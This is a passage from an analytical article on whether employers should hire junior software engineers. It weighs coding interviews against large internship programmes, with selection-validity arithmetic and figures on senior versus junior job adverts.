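Whether Rieseberg's decision harms junior engineers depends on whether his test still worked. If the job has changed as much as he thinks, the test had already stopped helping juniors stand out. If he is wrong, he has removed one of the few ways for an unknown applicant to beat someone with a better CV. He does look for prototypes in portfolios, and a junior can build those without having had a job. Other employers may rely more on famous universities, which Voss says already supply a growing share of new graduates in software engineering.

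But Voss's explanation is incomplete. Voss dates the collapse to about 2023, when coding interviews were more useful than they are now. Some of Anthropic's managers also say they need fewer people because of AI. Better interviews would help them choose among junior engineers but would not create more work for those engineers to do.

Voss argues that employers should want juniors anyway, because they are available and much cheaper. Senior engineers are getting more expensive, and 71% of the growth in software job adverts between May 2025 and May 2026 was for senior positions. Hochstein adds that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors. This argument probably won't persuade a manager with one post to fill, because every employer would benefit from new senior engineers but would prefer another company to pay for training them.

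Large internship programmes, like the ones Shopify and Cloudflare are expanding, avoid much of the problem of choosing juniors by interview. The company takes on many people, watches them work for a few months and can offer jobs to the best. If it has 1,000 interns and 100 permanent jobs, and performance during the internship has a validity of 0.6, the average person hired would outperform about 85% of the interns. Choosing from the same group by structured interviews with a validity of 0.42 would lower that to about 77%. With three-month internships, the company would be paying for 250 years of work, though it would get some useful software in return. The other 900 interns would gain experience but wouldn't get a permanent job there.

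A programme of that size could also test Rieseberg's claim about coding interviews, which a single team is too small to test. If the company gave all its interns a coding interview in their first week and hid the results from their supervisors, it could probably detect a correlation as small as 0.1 between the interview scores and the supervisors' ratings.
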